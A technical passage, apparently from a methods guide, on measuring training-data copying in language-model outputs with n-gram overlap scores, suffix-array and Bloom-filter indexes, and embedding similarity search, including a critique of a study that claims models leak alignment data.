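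The second rule matters most where copying is rare. When Comma continued everyday sentences, 130 outputs had a match of at least 50 tokens, but 36 of those were only loops. Counting them would have raised the copying rate from 0.9% to 1.3%. With no prompt, only 10 of the 1,777 outputs with a match were loops, so they hardly affected the rate.

Testers also need a rule for refusals. Aerni and colleagues removed outputs that began with phrases like "I can't assist", along with any shorter than 20 characters. A tester who does this should report how many outputs were removed, because if a model refuses half of the requests, the copying rate among the remaining outputs overstates how much it copies in practice.

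Text copied from the prompt should also be excluded. A model asked to write an essay about a famous quotation will probably repeat it, and a match with the thousands of web pages that contain the quotation is not evidence of memorisation. The PropMe team searched only what the model wrote after the prompt, but the model can repeat the prompt in its answer. Aerni and colleagues therefore subtracted from each match's length the length of the longest string it shared with the prompt. An 80-character match that shares a 45-character string with the prompt counts as 35, which is below the threshold of 50.

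Subtracting the prompt from the source text by exact matching can fail because of small formatting differences. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), language models wrote research papers from the title and abstract of a real one, and the researchers measured how much text each result shared with the rest of the original. GPT-4o had slightly more overlap than the other models, probably because it nearly copied the abstract, which was not fully subtracted from the original's PDF text because the line breaks and hyphenation differed. The tester should clean up spaces, hyphens and line breaks in both texts in the same way before subtracting one from the other.

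## Measuring n-gram overlap

After collecting and cleaning the outputs, the tester measures how much of their wording already occurs in the corpus. Several scores exist, and the same output can appear copied under one and original under another.

### Scores against one training text

The ScratchGAN test used the trigram cosine, which compares an output with one training sentence at a time. This works well for detecting a generator that copies whole sentences. If an output repeats a 25-token sentence but replaces one token in the middle, three of its 23 trigrams change, so its score against the original is still 20/23 = 0.87.

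The cosine falls when the two texts differ in length. If a chatbot copies a ten-token answer from a 1,000-token article, all 8 of the answer's trigrams are among the article's 998, but the cosine is 8/√(8 × 998) = 0.09.

Containment doesn't have this problem. It is the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the other text, so the ten-token answer scores 8/8 = 100%. Developers use the same idea to clean training data. *DataComp-LM* (2024) describes a program that deletes a paragraph if more than a set share of its n-grams appeared in earlier text.

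The longest match is the best score for finding a single long copied passage, but it doesn't show how much of the rest of the output is copied. An output with one copied run of 40 tokens and 200 original tokens has the same longest match as an output made entirely of copied 40-token runs.

### A sentence stitched from three sources

All of these scores can miss cut-and-paste text. For example, a 32-token output could join pieces of three 25-token training sentences, with 10 tokens from the first and 11 from each of the others, where no n-gram that crosses a join occurs in the corpus.

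The output has 30 trigrams. The run of 10 tokens contains 8 and the two runs of 11 contain 9 each, so 26 of the 30 occur in the corpus, and the other four cross the joins. No single sentence supplies more than 9, so the best cosine is 9/√(30 × 23) = 0.34. That is a little above the highest score in the ScratchGAN table, 0.25, and far below the 0.87 of a lightly edited copy. A tester who looked only at the nearest sentence would see that about a third of the output matches it and would probably conclude that the rest was new. Printing three neighbours might reveal the copying here, but it would not help if the output came from eight sentences.

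N-gram novelty across the whole corpus does reveal the copying, since only 4 of the 30 trigrams (13%) are new. By comparison, McCoy and colleagues found that 31% of the trigrams in human-written Wikipedia text were absent from a training set of 103 million words.

This result depends on n, because each join creates n − 1 new n-grams. With n = 10, the same output has 18 new 10-grams out of 23, so its novelty is 78%, although every word in it is copied. Coverage, the share of an output's tokens that lie inside some match of at least a given length, avoids this problem. All 32 tokens here lie in copied runs of 10 or more, so coverage at that length is 100%. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, report coverage for runs of at least 10 words. Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, report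 the share of words outside every such match, at a range of lengths.

| Score | Stitched output | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram cosine, nearest sentence | 0.34 | Copies of whole sentences |
| Trigram containment, nearest sentence | 30% | A short output and a long document |
| Longest match | 11 tokens | One long copied passage |
| Trigram novelty, whole corpus | 13% | Stitched text, if the corpus is small |
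| 10-gram novelty, whole corpus | 78% | Comparing a model with human text |
| Coverage by runs of 10 or more tokens | 100% | Stitched text, if the corpus is large |

### A score for each token

McCoy and colleagues wanted a single number to compare across hundreds of settings. Their pointwise duplication score gives each token the size of the smallest novel n-gram that ends at that token, and a text's score is the average over its tokens. A higher score means more copying.

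In the stitched output, the first token of the second run ends a novel bigram, so it scores 2. The next token ends a familiar bigram but a novel trigram, so it scores 3. The score rises by one with each token until the eleventh, which scores 12, and the average for the run is 7.

A copied passage of 1,000 words would average about 500 and dominate the overall average, so McCoy and colleagues capped each token's score at 5 in their main results. The cap also hides stitching. With the cap, the eleven tokens average 49/11 = 4.45, almost exactly what they measured for human-written web text (4.47). A tester who suspects stitching should use the uncapped score or the coverage.

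Novelty scores also treat an n-gram that occurs once in the corpus the same as one that occurs a million times. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) uses a score that takes frequency into account. For each word, it finds the longest run of preceding words that occurs in the corpus and calculates how often the word follows that run. An expression whose words rarely follow one another in the corpus gets a high score, even if the corpus contains it.

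### Bloom filters

A simple loop can compare every output with ScratchGAN's 300,000 training sentences. For a corpus of trillions of tokens, the tester needs an index, which takes a long time to build but makes each search fast.

The smallest kind is a Bloom filter. It is a long row of bits, all 0 at first, with several hash functions that each map a string to a position in the row. To add a string, the program sets the bits at its positions to 1. To look up a string, it checks those bits. If any of them is 0, the string is certainly absent. If all of them are 1, the string is probably present, but it may be a false positive because other strings can set the same bits.

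Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, built a Bloom filter for the Pile, a public corpus of 1,254 GB. The filter takes up only 27 GB, partly because they cut each document into consecutive blocks of 50 characters and stored only those blocks. To check an output, the program looks up every 50-character window in it and joins matches that start exactly 50 characters apart. A copied run of at least 99 characters must contain a whole block, but a shorter run may contain only parts of two blocks, in which case the search misses it.

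Marone and Van Durme set the false-positive rate at one in a thousand. A 1,000-character output has 951 50-character windows, so it will have about one false match on average, and a single match is very weak evidence of copying. Two false matches exactly 50 characters apart should occur in only about one such output in a thousand. When they checked newspaper articles that were newer than the Pile, they found only isolated matches. At least one of these was a genuine match on the name of the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, which is exactly 50 characters long with the punctuation after it.

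A Bloom filter cannot show which document a match came from, so a reader cannot tell whether the matching text is from a licence or a novel. It therefore works best as a first pass. *StarCoder* (2023) describes an editor extension that checks the StarCoder model's output against a 26 GB filter, after which users can look into any matches with a full search index. Because a filter contains only hashes, a company could also publish one for a secret corpus without publishing the text.

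### Suffix arrays

A suffix array can count every occurrence of an n-gram and locate the documents that contain it. To build one, a program takes the text from each position to the end of the corpus and sorts all of these texts alphabetically. For the six-word corpus "the cat sat on the mat", the sorted list is:

1. cat sat on the mat
2. mat
3. on the mat
4. sat on the mat
5. the cat sat on the mat
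6. the mat

The program stores only the starting positions, in this order. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. For example, "The" begins entries 5 and 6, so it occurs twice. The program finds a phrase by checking the middle entry, discarding the half of the list that can't contain the phrase, and repeating. With six trillion tokens, it needs about 43 steps to find where the phrase's entries begin and as many again to find where they end.

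*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) builds suffix arrays for public corpora of up to three trillion tokens. The index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the suffix array, and it can stay on disk during a search. On a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, counting an n-gram took less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common it was. A marker separates the documents, so a match can't span two of them.

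The main drawback is the storage required. The index that Barmina and colleagues built for OLMo 3's corpus fills 52 TB and took 60,000 to 70,000 hours of processor time to build. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index to reduce storage. It stores raw bytes instead of tokens, so queries don't depend on a particular tokeniser.

### Tracing every copied run

Counting one n-gram is not enough for a copying test, since the tester doesn't know in advance which part of an output is copied. A 450-token output contains about 100,000 different runs. *OLMoTrace* avoids searching for each of them separately:

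1. Starting from each token of the output, find the longest run that occurs in the corpus. Discard any run that lies inside another.
2. Estimate how rare each remaining run is by multiplying the corpus frequencies of its tokens. Keep the rarest runs, at most 5% as many as the output has tokens.
3. Retrieve up to ten training documents for each run.
4. Merge runs that overlap, and merge snippets that come from the same document.
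5. Rank the documents by how many of their distinctive words they share with the prompt and the output.

The first step needs only one search per token. Suppose the output contains "the cat slept" and the corpus is the six-word one above. Alphabetically, the phrase belongs between entries 5 and 6 in the list, so the corpus text that shares the longest beginning with it must be one of these two. "The cat sat on the mat" shares two words and "the mat" shares one, so the longest match is "the cat". With this method, tracing a 458-token response through a corpus of 4.6 trillion tokens took about 4.5 seconds on average.

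Lu and colleagues have a similar shortcut for indexes that allow only yes-or-no lookups, such as Bloom filters. If a run of ten words occurs in the corpus, its last nine words do too, so the search can continue from where it stopped instead of starting again. This takes at most two lookups per word of output.

OLMoTrace is designed to show users where a phrase might have come from, so a tester who wants to measure copying should change some of its rules. Step 1 ends runs at full stops and line breaks, which splits a copied paragraph into matches no longer than one sentence. Step 2 discards most matches, so the tester should calculate novelty and coverage before it. In step 4, merging can create a false match. If "a b c d" and "c d e f" occur in different documents, the merged run "a b c d e f" may occur in neither.

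Barmina and colleagues wrote their own version of the tool, SimpleTrace, partly for these reasons. It lets runs cross sentence boundaries, ignores runs shorter than four tokens, and merges overlapping runs only if the combined run occurs in the corpus. It also looks up the output as a whole. On 64 pieces of training text from the six-trillion-token corpus, it took 7.4 seconds, while their reconstruction of OLMoTrace took 141 seconds.

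### Choices that change the result

All these indexes look for exact matches, so a trivial difference in formatting can hide a copy. Nik Khah (2026) demonstrated this in *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, using twelve passages from the middle of six famous novels that certainly occur many times in the training corpus of OLMo 2. Nik Khah lengthened each passage a word at a time and counted the exact matches. For most passages, the count held steady up to forty words. For a few, it fell to a tenth or less somewhere past 25 words because the copies differed in formatting, and one passage had no matches left by ten words. A 140-word paragraph typically had no exact match.

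A model that writes straight quotation marks where the corpus has curly ones can copy a whole page and produce only short matches. The tester should standardise punctuation, spaces and line breaks before building the index, because a finished index is hard to change, and then clean each output in the same way. Marone and Van Durme standardised spaces so that copied code would match at any level of indentation. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* ignores capitalisation when comparing machine-written papers with their sources.

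Standardising can also go too far, because removing capitals and punctuation makes more phrases match by chance. The human text used as a baseline must therefore go through the same steps as the outputs.

Tokenisation also matters. Treating one apostrophe differently changed a ScratchGAN score from 0.15 to 0.23. In an index of tokens, the first word of a sentence can have different tokens depending on whether a space precedes it, so Barmina and colleagues looked up each prompt both with and without the space. McCoy and colleagues converted GPT-2's output back to ordinary text and split it into words again, which let them count words for all their models. Thresholds also need a stated unit, since 50 characters is only about 8 words, far less text than 50 tokens.

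The right n depends on the size of the corpus. In a large part of the Pile, Marone and Van Durme found that 79% of 10-character strings also occurred elsewhere, compared with 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings. Liu and colleagues took human documents that were not in their 360-billion-token version of the Pile and measured, for each token, the longest run of text just before it that occurred in the corpus. The median was six tokens. Trigram novelty is thus nearly useless for a corpus of this size, because almost every trigram a competent writer produces is already there. Testers often look for matches of 8 to 13 words to detect overlap and treat matches of 50 tokens as evidence of memorisation. Any one threshold can mislead, so it is safer to report novelty or coverage for a range of lengths.

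For code, exact search also fails when a model renames variables, because every new name interrupts the match. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that, when variables were renamed, OLMoTrace was better than a rival method at finding the source of 7-token snippets but much worse for snippets longer than 15 tokens.

A search may also return zero matches because the server is down or the query is in the wrong format, which can look like evidence of no copying. Nik Khah began every batch of searches with "It is a truth universally acknowledged" and rejected the batch if that search returned zero matches.

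### RAVEN

With a set of tests named RAVEN, McCoy and colleagues made the first broad measurement of n-gram novelty in neural language models. They tested three models trained on Wikitext-103, a collection of 103 million words from Wikipedia. One was an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. The others were a Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and Transformer-XL, which combines features of both. They also tested GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on 7.7 billion words from web pages.

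Each model received 1,000 prompts from human-written documents that it had not trained on. For the Wikipedia models, each prompt was 512 words long and the model wrote the next 1,000 words. The baseline was the text the human author had written after the prompt. An n-gram counted as copied if it occurred in the training set, in the prompt or earlier in the same output, although leaving out the prompt and earlier output made little difference.

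The models produced fewer novel short n-grams than people did. On Wikitext-103, 2–3% of the models' bigrams were novel, against 6% in the human text. For trigrams, the figures were 17–22% and 31%. Among the models, the LSTM had the smallest share of novel bigrams and trigrams and the Transformer the largest. McCoy and colleagues suspect that the LSTM relies more on the last few words and so repeats familiar pairs and triples.

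Runs of more than six words were novel more often in the models' text than in the human authors' text. The models therefore did not mostly stitch together long passages, but this average doesn't show rare cases of extreme copying. GPT-2 sometimes reproduced passages of more than 1,000 words from its training set. All the models occasionally copied 100 words or more, usually text that occurred many times in training. Wikitext-103 has 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and many of their sentences are the same. All three Wikipedia models reproduced one 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in the training set. Such a case would barely change the n-gram novelty of a whole sample, so a tester should always report the longest match as well.

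### Novelty and quality

In RAVEN, McCoy and colleagues also found that output was more novel with a higher k in top-k sampling, a higher p in top-p sampling, or a higher temperature. Top-k sampling lets a model choose only among the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling uses the smallest group of tokens whose total probability reaches p. Raising the temperature makes improbable tokens more likely. The result makes sense because a model gives high probabilities to continuations like those it saw in training, and lower probabilities to unusual ones.

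However, every change that raised novelty also lowered quality. The team tried 336 combinations of models, prompt lengths and sampling settings, too many for human raters, so it estimated quality using perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text was to another language model. This measure is imperfect because repetitive text is also predictable. None of the Wikipedia models matched the human text's combination of novelty and quality at any setting. GPT-2 came close with p = 0.95, with a perplexity of 93.7 and a capped duplication score of 4.41, compared with 89.4 and 4.47 for the human text.

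*Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) reports a similar result for a newer open model. As the temperature rose, n-gram originality kept increasing, but beyond some point the text got worse. A developer could therefore lower a measured copying rate by raising the temperature, even if the model then wrote nonsense. Copying rates are comparable only if the sampling settings are the same and the text quality is similar.

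### What newer models show

*Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using RUSTY-DAWG* (Merrill, Elazar and Smith, 2024) found the reverse of RAVEN's main pattern in a larger model trained on a larger corpus. Text from Pythia 12B was less novel than human writing for runs of more than four tokens.

Liu and colleagues compared the output of Llama 2 and some older models with the Pile. When a model always chose the most probable token, its matches were longer than those in human writing. Top-p sampling produced match lengths closest to the human ones. Larger models had slightly longer matches. OLMo 3's unprompted outputs still contained long copied passages.

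The evidence on chat models conflicts. Lu and colleagues asked models such as ChatGPT and Llama 2 Chat to write passages of novels, poems and speeches, then searched 900 million web documents for matching wording. They measured the share of words outside any match at a range of match lengths, and combined these shares into one originality score. Professional authors and historical figures scored 66% higher than the models on average. Fine-tuning on human preferences, which turns a base model into a chat assistant, lowered the models' scores by 30%. Neither asking ChatGPT to be bold and creative nor raising p made a significant difference.

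Anand and colleagues found the opposite order. They gave base models and their chat versions the openings of human-written news stories, essays, opinion pieces, fiction and scientific abstracts, then searched web text from before 2023 for the models' continuations and the human ones. In all five kinds of writing, the human continuations overlapped most with the web text, followed by those of the base models and then those of the chat models.

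The studies treated the human texts differently, which probably explains part of this conflict. Lu and colleagues excluded web documents that copied or quoted the human text they were scoring. In Anand and colleagues' experiment, the gaps were largest where the web text came from nearly the same sources as the human writing, which suggests that many of the human texts matched their own published copies.

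Neither that nor the choice of score explains why the two studies disagree about fine-tuning. Anand and colleagues mainly used the average length of the longest match starting at each word, which gives great weight to long runs. For a 100-word text, one copied run of 100 words gives an average of 50.5, while ten separate runs of 10 words give 5.5. But the three groups ranked in the same order on coverage, which is equal in those two cases.

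The age of the index may be part of the explanation. Newer chat models learn from recent web pages and fine-tuning data that an index of pre-2023 text lacks, so some phrases they copied would appear to be new. To test this, one could search an open model's complete training data, including its fine-tuning data, after removing copies of the human texts being compared.

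## Measuring closeness with sentence embeddings

Exact search can't find a copy that the generator has reworded. If an output changes every third word of a training sentence, the two share no trigrams, and the output looks new to a trigram search. An embedding search may still find the source, but its scores are much harder to interpret than counts of shared words.

### Running the search

1. Split the outputs and the corpus into units of similar size, such as sentences or windows of 100 tokens.
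2. Strip out the prompt and any special tokens, the markers that chat formats place around each message.
3. Run all the units through one embedding model with the same settings.
4. Scale each embedding to length 1 by dividing its numbers by its length.
5. Compute the cosine similarity between each output and each training unit, directly or with an approximate index.
6. For each output, keep the k training units with the highest scores. A k of 3 to 10 is usually enough.
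7. Read those pairs.

Fixed windows should overlap. With 100-token windows that start every 50 tokens, any run of up to 50 tokens lies inside at least one window, though this doubles the number of embeddings for the corpus. Special tokens must be removed because identical markers in both texts make unrelated texts look alike.

The settings in step 3 can change the scores substantially. Some embedding models have one mode for search queries and another for documents. *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data* (2026) matched survey answers to reference statements, and using the two modes widened the spread of similarity scores from about 0.05 to about 0.15. In a copying test, however, using both modes may make an exact copy score below 1, because each mode gives the same text a different embedding. A tester can check this by scoring a known copy first.

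After step 4, the dot product of two embeddings is their cosine similarity. The embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) from the earlier example become (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and their dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, as before. One matrix multiplication therefore computes all the similarities. If the rows of A are the output embeddings and the rows of B are the training embeddings, row i of ABᵀ holds the similarity of output i to every training unit, and the largest entry in that row marks the nearest neighbour.

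Storing embeddings is easy for a small corpus. An embedding of 3,072 numbers, a common size for commercial models, takes about 12 kilobytes, so a million of them take about 12 GB. Six trillion tokens cut into 50-token units would need about 1.5 petabytes, nearly thirty times as much as the 52 TB index that Barmina and colleagues use to search the same corpus for exact matches. They used embeddings only to choose prompts, measuring how close each prompt was to the nearest of 10,000 random training documents. Two embedding models agreed on which set of prompts was closer to the training data, but 10,000 documents are far too few to find the source of a particular output.

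An approximate index makes large searches faster, for example by sorting the embeddings into clusters and checking only the clusters closest to the output. It sometimes misses the true nearest neighbour, so the tester should first search for a few hundred units from the corpus itself. Each search should return a score of 1.

### Long texts hide short copies

The embedding of a long text behaves roughly like an average over its sentences, so one copied sentence has little influence on it. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, worked out the size of this effect for an idealised model that simply averages. If a document has k sentences and their embeddings have an average cosine similarity of c to one another, then the average similarity between a sentence and the whole document is

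√((1 + (k − 1)c) / k)

If a generator copies one sentence word for word from a ten-sentence document with c = 0.1, the copy scores on average only √(1.9/10) = 0.44 against its source. An uncopied sentence on the same subject from elsewhere in the corpus could easily score higher and push the source off the list. The average score falls to 0.34 if the document has 50 sentences, and rises to 0.74 if it has ten sentences that keep to one theme, so that c = 0.5.

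Real embedding models process the whole text together, so the formula is only a guide. To test it, Gao and colleagues joined ten sentences from arXiv papers into one text, embedded it with bge-large, and compared the result with the embeddings of the separate sentences. They did this 600 times, with neighbouring sentences, sentences from further apart, and random ones. The more the ten sentences differed from one another, the further the text's embedding was from theirs (rank correlation 0.88).

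The same dilution happens when the output is long and only one of its sentences comes from the corpus, so both the output and the corpus text need to be split. The pieces should not be too small, because very short ones match by chance. When Barmina and colleagues looked for outputs from ordinary sentence prompts that appeared whole in the corpus, most of the matches were short, such as "Thank you!". Searching by both sentence and paragraph is a reasonable compromise.

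Embedding models also limit how much text they accept. *FicSim* (2025) gives a limit of 2,048 tokens for Google's Gemini Embedding, and *Algorithm Selection with Zero Domain Knowledge via Text Embeddings* (2026) gives 8,192 for the newer version, described in *Gemini Embedding 2* (2026). If software silently cuts off the part of a document past the limit, the search can't find anything copied from that part.

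### A search of 939,000 fine-tuning samples

Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, used an embedding search to look for copies of fine-tuning data. They tested OLMo 2 13B, whose developer has published the 939,000 question-and-answer samples from one stage of its fine-tuning. They embedded these samples with gemini-embedding-001 and generated a million outputs by giving the model only the opening of its chat format. They then found the sample nearest to each output, and counted the output as memorised in meaning if the similarity was above 0.95.

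They compared this with edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Dividing the edit distance by the length of the longer text and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score. A score above 0.9 commonly counts as approximate memorisation. Almost none of the 100,000 outputs scored that high.

One pair shows why the two measures disagree. The output and the training sample both ask for the value of 12³ × 6⁴ ÷ 432 and give the right answer, 5184. They also share the same garbled working, in which the exponents appear as ordinary digits, as in "(12)3 x 64". The four wrong answer options and a few words around the problem differ. Most readers would call the output a copy, and the embedding similarity is 0.986, but the edit-distance score is 0.699, well below the cut-off of 0.9.

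Barbero and colleagues estimate that string matching undercounts memorisation at least tenfold. The lay summary published with *Extracting alignment data in open models* at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference makes the stronger claim that models leak at least ten times more training data than people previously believed.

### Does string matching miss nine copies in ten?

The experiment does not support the wider claim, since it compares two ways of scoring outputs from the same model. Even the narrower claim is hard to check, because the paper charts the scores but does not state the two rates behind the factor of ten. That ratio also depends on both cut-offs, and would shrink if the embedding cut-off were raised from 0.95 to 0.97 or the edit-distance cut-off were lowered. The team chose 0.95 by reading pairs at different similarity levels, and acknowledges that the choice affects the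 measured rate.

The comparison also uses a poor kind of string matching, edit distance over whole texts, which penalises any difference in length. If one text is half as long as the other, at least half of the longer text must be deleted, so the similarity score can't exceed 0.5 even if the shorter text is a perfect excerpt. In another of the published pairs, the output is a question about a bank loan followed by its answer. The training sample has nearly the same question but adds answer options and reasoning, which make it about twice as long. The pair scores 0.97 by embedding and 0.43 by edit distance. The longest match and containment don't penalise extra length in this way.

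The paper prints seven pairs that score 0.95 or more, and five of them share a run of at least 13 words. The loan pair shares 18 words in a row, and a pair about putting out a fire with petrol shares 23. An n-gram search would have found these five. Only two pairs have no shared run of ten words, and they are the least convincing as copies:

- Both texts ask how tall Emily is now. She was 54 inches tall in one and 55 in the other, and the sibling is a brother in one and a sister in the other.
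- Both texts are lists of equations to solve, with the same phrases between them, such as "Teacher asked me this". All the equations are different.

These seven pairs were chosen as illustrations, so they can't show how often each kind occurs. But they suggest that much of the undercount comes from the choice of edit distance, and that many of the copies only an embedding search can find are debatable.

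The experiment also had no held-out control. The closest substitute is a comparison of two prompts, with 1,000 outputs each. When the model received only the marker that opens any document, its outputs had an average similarity of 0.857 to their nearest fine-tuning samples, compared with 0.892 when it received the opening of the chat format. The outputs from the bare marker are not a proper control, since the model had still trained on the fine-tuning data, but they show that scores well above 0.8 are normal for this setup.

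The published examples show that a score at that level means little. A question about the number of days between two dates scores 0.85 against an exercise about the hours a professor needs to mark students' work, though they share almost nothing except that both are word problems with numbered steps. Two problems about renting a car for $40 a day score 0.90 but involve calculating different costs. The nearest neighbour of a question about the musical that contains "September Song" is a question about who wrote "Send In the Clowns", with a score of 0.75.

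### The same example or the same kind of example

Barbero and colleagues still have a good reason to use embeddings, because they wanted to know whether a developer's expensive training data can leak in a form that someone else could use. For that purpose, two maths problems that differ only in their answer options count as the same training example, since a model would learn the same thing from both. The paper therefore extends the term "training data" to cover texts that mean the same as the originals.

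They also tested whether the outputs were useful by fine-tuning a smaller model, OLMo 2 7B, on a filtered set of about 930,000 samples. This version scored 60.5% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 61.2% for a version fine-tuned on the real data. It did better on school maths problems (78.5% against 73.8%) but worse on harder maths (17.1% against 20.8%) and on following instructions (50.3% against 66.2%).

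This shows that the outputs are good training data, but not that they are copies. A model that had learned to write new problems of the same kind would also produce useful training data. Embedding similarity can't distinguish copying from learning, because it is high both when a model repeats a problem and when it has learned the general form and fills in new details.

Deciding between them requires comparing models that trained on the text with models that did not, as van den Burg and Williams do. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a version called counterfactual memorisation, which compares the models' average accuracy on the text. The difference would probably be small for the equations. The fine-tuning data contains at least one other list with the same phrases and different equations, so a model could learn the pattern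 without the matching sample. The difference might be large for the problem with the garbled exponents, because nobody would arrive at those errors independently.

A reader who can't retrain the model can still check whether the two texts share mistakes, unusual numbers or strange phrasing. These are better evidence of copying than a high similarity score.

*Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) warns that its similarity measure cannot distinguish leaked information from legitimate similarity. The study tried to stop the model Pythia-2.8B from repeating its training text, and counted outputs that had a cosine similarity above 0.8 to the original text without reproducing it exactly. At one setting, exact reproduction fell, but the share of these similar outputs rose from 30.7% to 35.6%. The model may have started paraphrasing what it had memorised, some exact copies may have become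 near-copies, or the outputs may only have been on the same subject as the original.

### Why a cosine of 0.95 has no fixed meaning

Cosines range from −1 to 1, and unrelated texts should score about 0, but many embedding models place all texts close together, so even unrelated ones score high. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, measured random pairs of comments from two political forums on Reddit. The average cosine was 0.111 with the embedding model all-mpnet-base-v2, 0.520 with BGE-base and 0.924 with DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to compare sentences. A score of 0.9 would therefore be unusually high with all-mpnet-base-v2 but below average with DeBERTa-v3.

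Training choices cause some of the crowding. Many embedding models are trained by contrast to score a text's match above many other texts. The training procedure divides all the cosines by a constant called the temperature before comparing them. The E5 models use a temperature of 0.01, so a lead of 0.05 in cosine becomes a lead of 5, which makes the match about 150 times as likely as a competing text. A model can therefore do well in training while keeping all its scores in a narrow band.

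*What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) scored 1,379 sentence pairs with six embedding models and compared the scores with human similarity ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. People rated 24.5% of the pairs at 0.8 or higher.

| Embedding model | Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 | Share of these that people also rated at least 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| paraphrase-mpnet-base-v2 | 26.1% | 67.2% |
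| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 26.9% | 63.9% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 41.8% | 52.3% |
| e5-base-v2 | 82.6% | 29.6% |
| gte-base | 84.5% | 29.0% |

Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 with one embedding model and 0.189 with another. A tester who applied a 0.8 cut-off from an all-mpnet study to e5 scores would mistakenly find copies nearly everywhere.

The models ranked the pairs about equally well, though, with rank correlations with the human ratings all between 0.81 and 0.86. Gao and colleagues likewise found that crowding varies widely between popular models that perform about equally well in practice. Crowding therefore does little harm to the search, and a tester can usually trust the order of the neighbours more than the scores. But two models still disagree on which of two pairs is more similar in 8% to 15% of cases.

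Tacheny corrects for this by fitting a rising curve that converts each model's cosines to the human scale. A simple version is 1/(1 + e^−(as+b)), where s is the cosine and the constants a and b are fitted to pairs that people have rated. For every model, 80% to 85% of the pairs with converted scores above 0.8 also had human ratings of at least 0.8. But the new scale depends on the ratings used to fit it, and the converted scores no longer matched human ratings on two datasets where people had rated pairs under other instructions. Rating how similar two sentences are in meaning is different from judging whether one copies the other, so a copying test would need its own examples to fit the curve.

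The six models' raw scores differed by 0.332 on average for pairs that people considered unrelated, but by only 0.080 for near-paraphrases. This partly supports high cut-offs like 0.95, because scores close to 1 are more comparable between models than scores in the middle. However, a difference of 0.08 is larger than the distance from 0.95 to 1.

### Length, topic and the size of the corpus

Text length alone can change the scores. Liu and Shu cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to different lengths and computed the average cosine similarity among them at each length. With BGE, the average rose from 0.452 for ten-word versions to 0.612 for 150-word versions. With DeBERTa it rose from 0.904 to 0.968, while with all-mpnet it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151. A generator can therefore appear closer to its training data than another simply because its answers are longer.

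This effect had already produced a false finding in an earlier study by Liu, which reported that comments by conservative users became more alike after late 2022, apparently because of ChatGPT. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the difference between conservative and liberal users remained. Subtracting the average embedding from each text's embedding, a standard correction for crowding, did not solve the problem, because very short and very long texts then scored higher than medium ones. Comparing texts only within the same length band worked better.

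Not every model has this problem. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) compared paragraphs with their paraphrases and found no embedding component that tracked text length closely enough to change the cosine much. It checked components one at a time, so it could have missed a small shift spread across many of them, but its result is consistent with the flat scores of all-mpnet. A tester can check whether a particular model has the problem by repeating the truncation experiment, which needs no human ratings.

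A shared topic or format also raises similarity scores. The ScratchGAN samples had Universal Sentence Encoder scores of up to 0.77 with sentences that had little in common with them except the subject, and the maths exercises in OLMo 2's fine-tuning data have similar layouts even when the problems differ.

The nearest neighbour's score can rise but not fall as the training corpus grows. A score of 0.85 against the closest of 939,000 training samples is therefore weaker evidence of copying than 0.85 against one text that the tester chose in advance, and a cut-off that works for 300,000 sentences may be too low for 300 million.

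### Numbers, names and negation

Small changes that alter the meaning of a text often have little effect on its embedding. In one of Barbero and colleagues' pairs, the output and the training sample give nearly identical instructions to round a list of integers to powers of 2. Their similarity is 0.97, even though the lists are completely different.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested how well embeddings represent numbers. Each of the 1,000 test items pairs a question, such as who owns over 15% of a company, with two answers that differ only in a number, such as 20% and 5%. A model succeeds if the right answer's embedding is closer to the question's. The 13 embedding models tested succeeded 54% of the time on average, against 50% for guessing. Models built from large language models averaged 56%, and older designs 51%. Accuracy was best for numbers like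 0.5 (62%) and no better than chance for four-digit integers. The task is harder than a copying test, which only requires embeddings to distinguish 20 from 5, because they must also reflect that 20 is more than 15. Still, the results suggest that a tester who cares about numbers should compare them separately.

Embeddings also make it hard to distinguish entities with similar names, according to *Knowledge Editing for Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Semantic Analysis* (2025). Shared names can also raise the score. *Focus On Facts* (2026) found that a model trained specifically to notice factual changes could still give a high score to two texts that shared many names, even when one got the relations between those names wrong.

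Negation is the best-known weakness of sentence embeddings. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) tested whether models score a sentence as more similar to its paraphrase or to its negation. When people had rated the paraphrase as nearly equivalent to the original, it beat the negation 77% of the time on average. When they had rated it one step lower, the two were about even. Models can still fail on a close paraphrase. For the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine models scored the negation higher than a close paraphrase, and the ninth gave a tie. One model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

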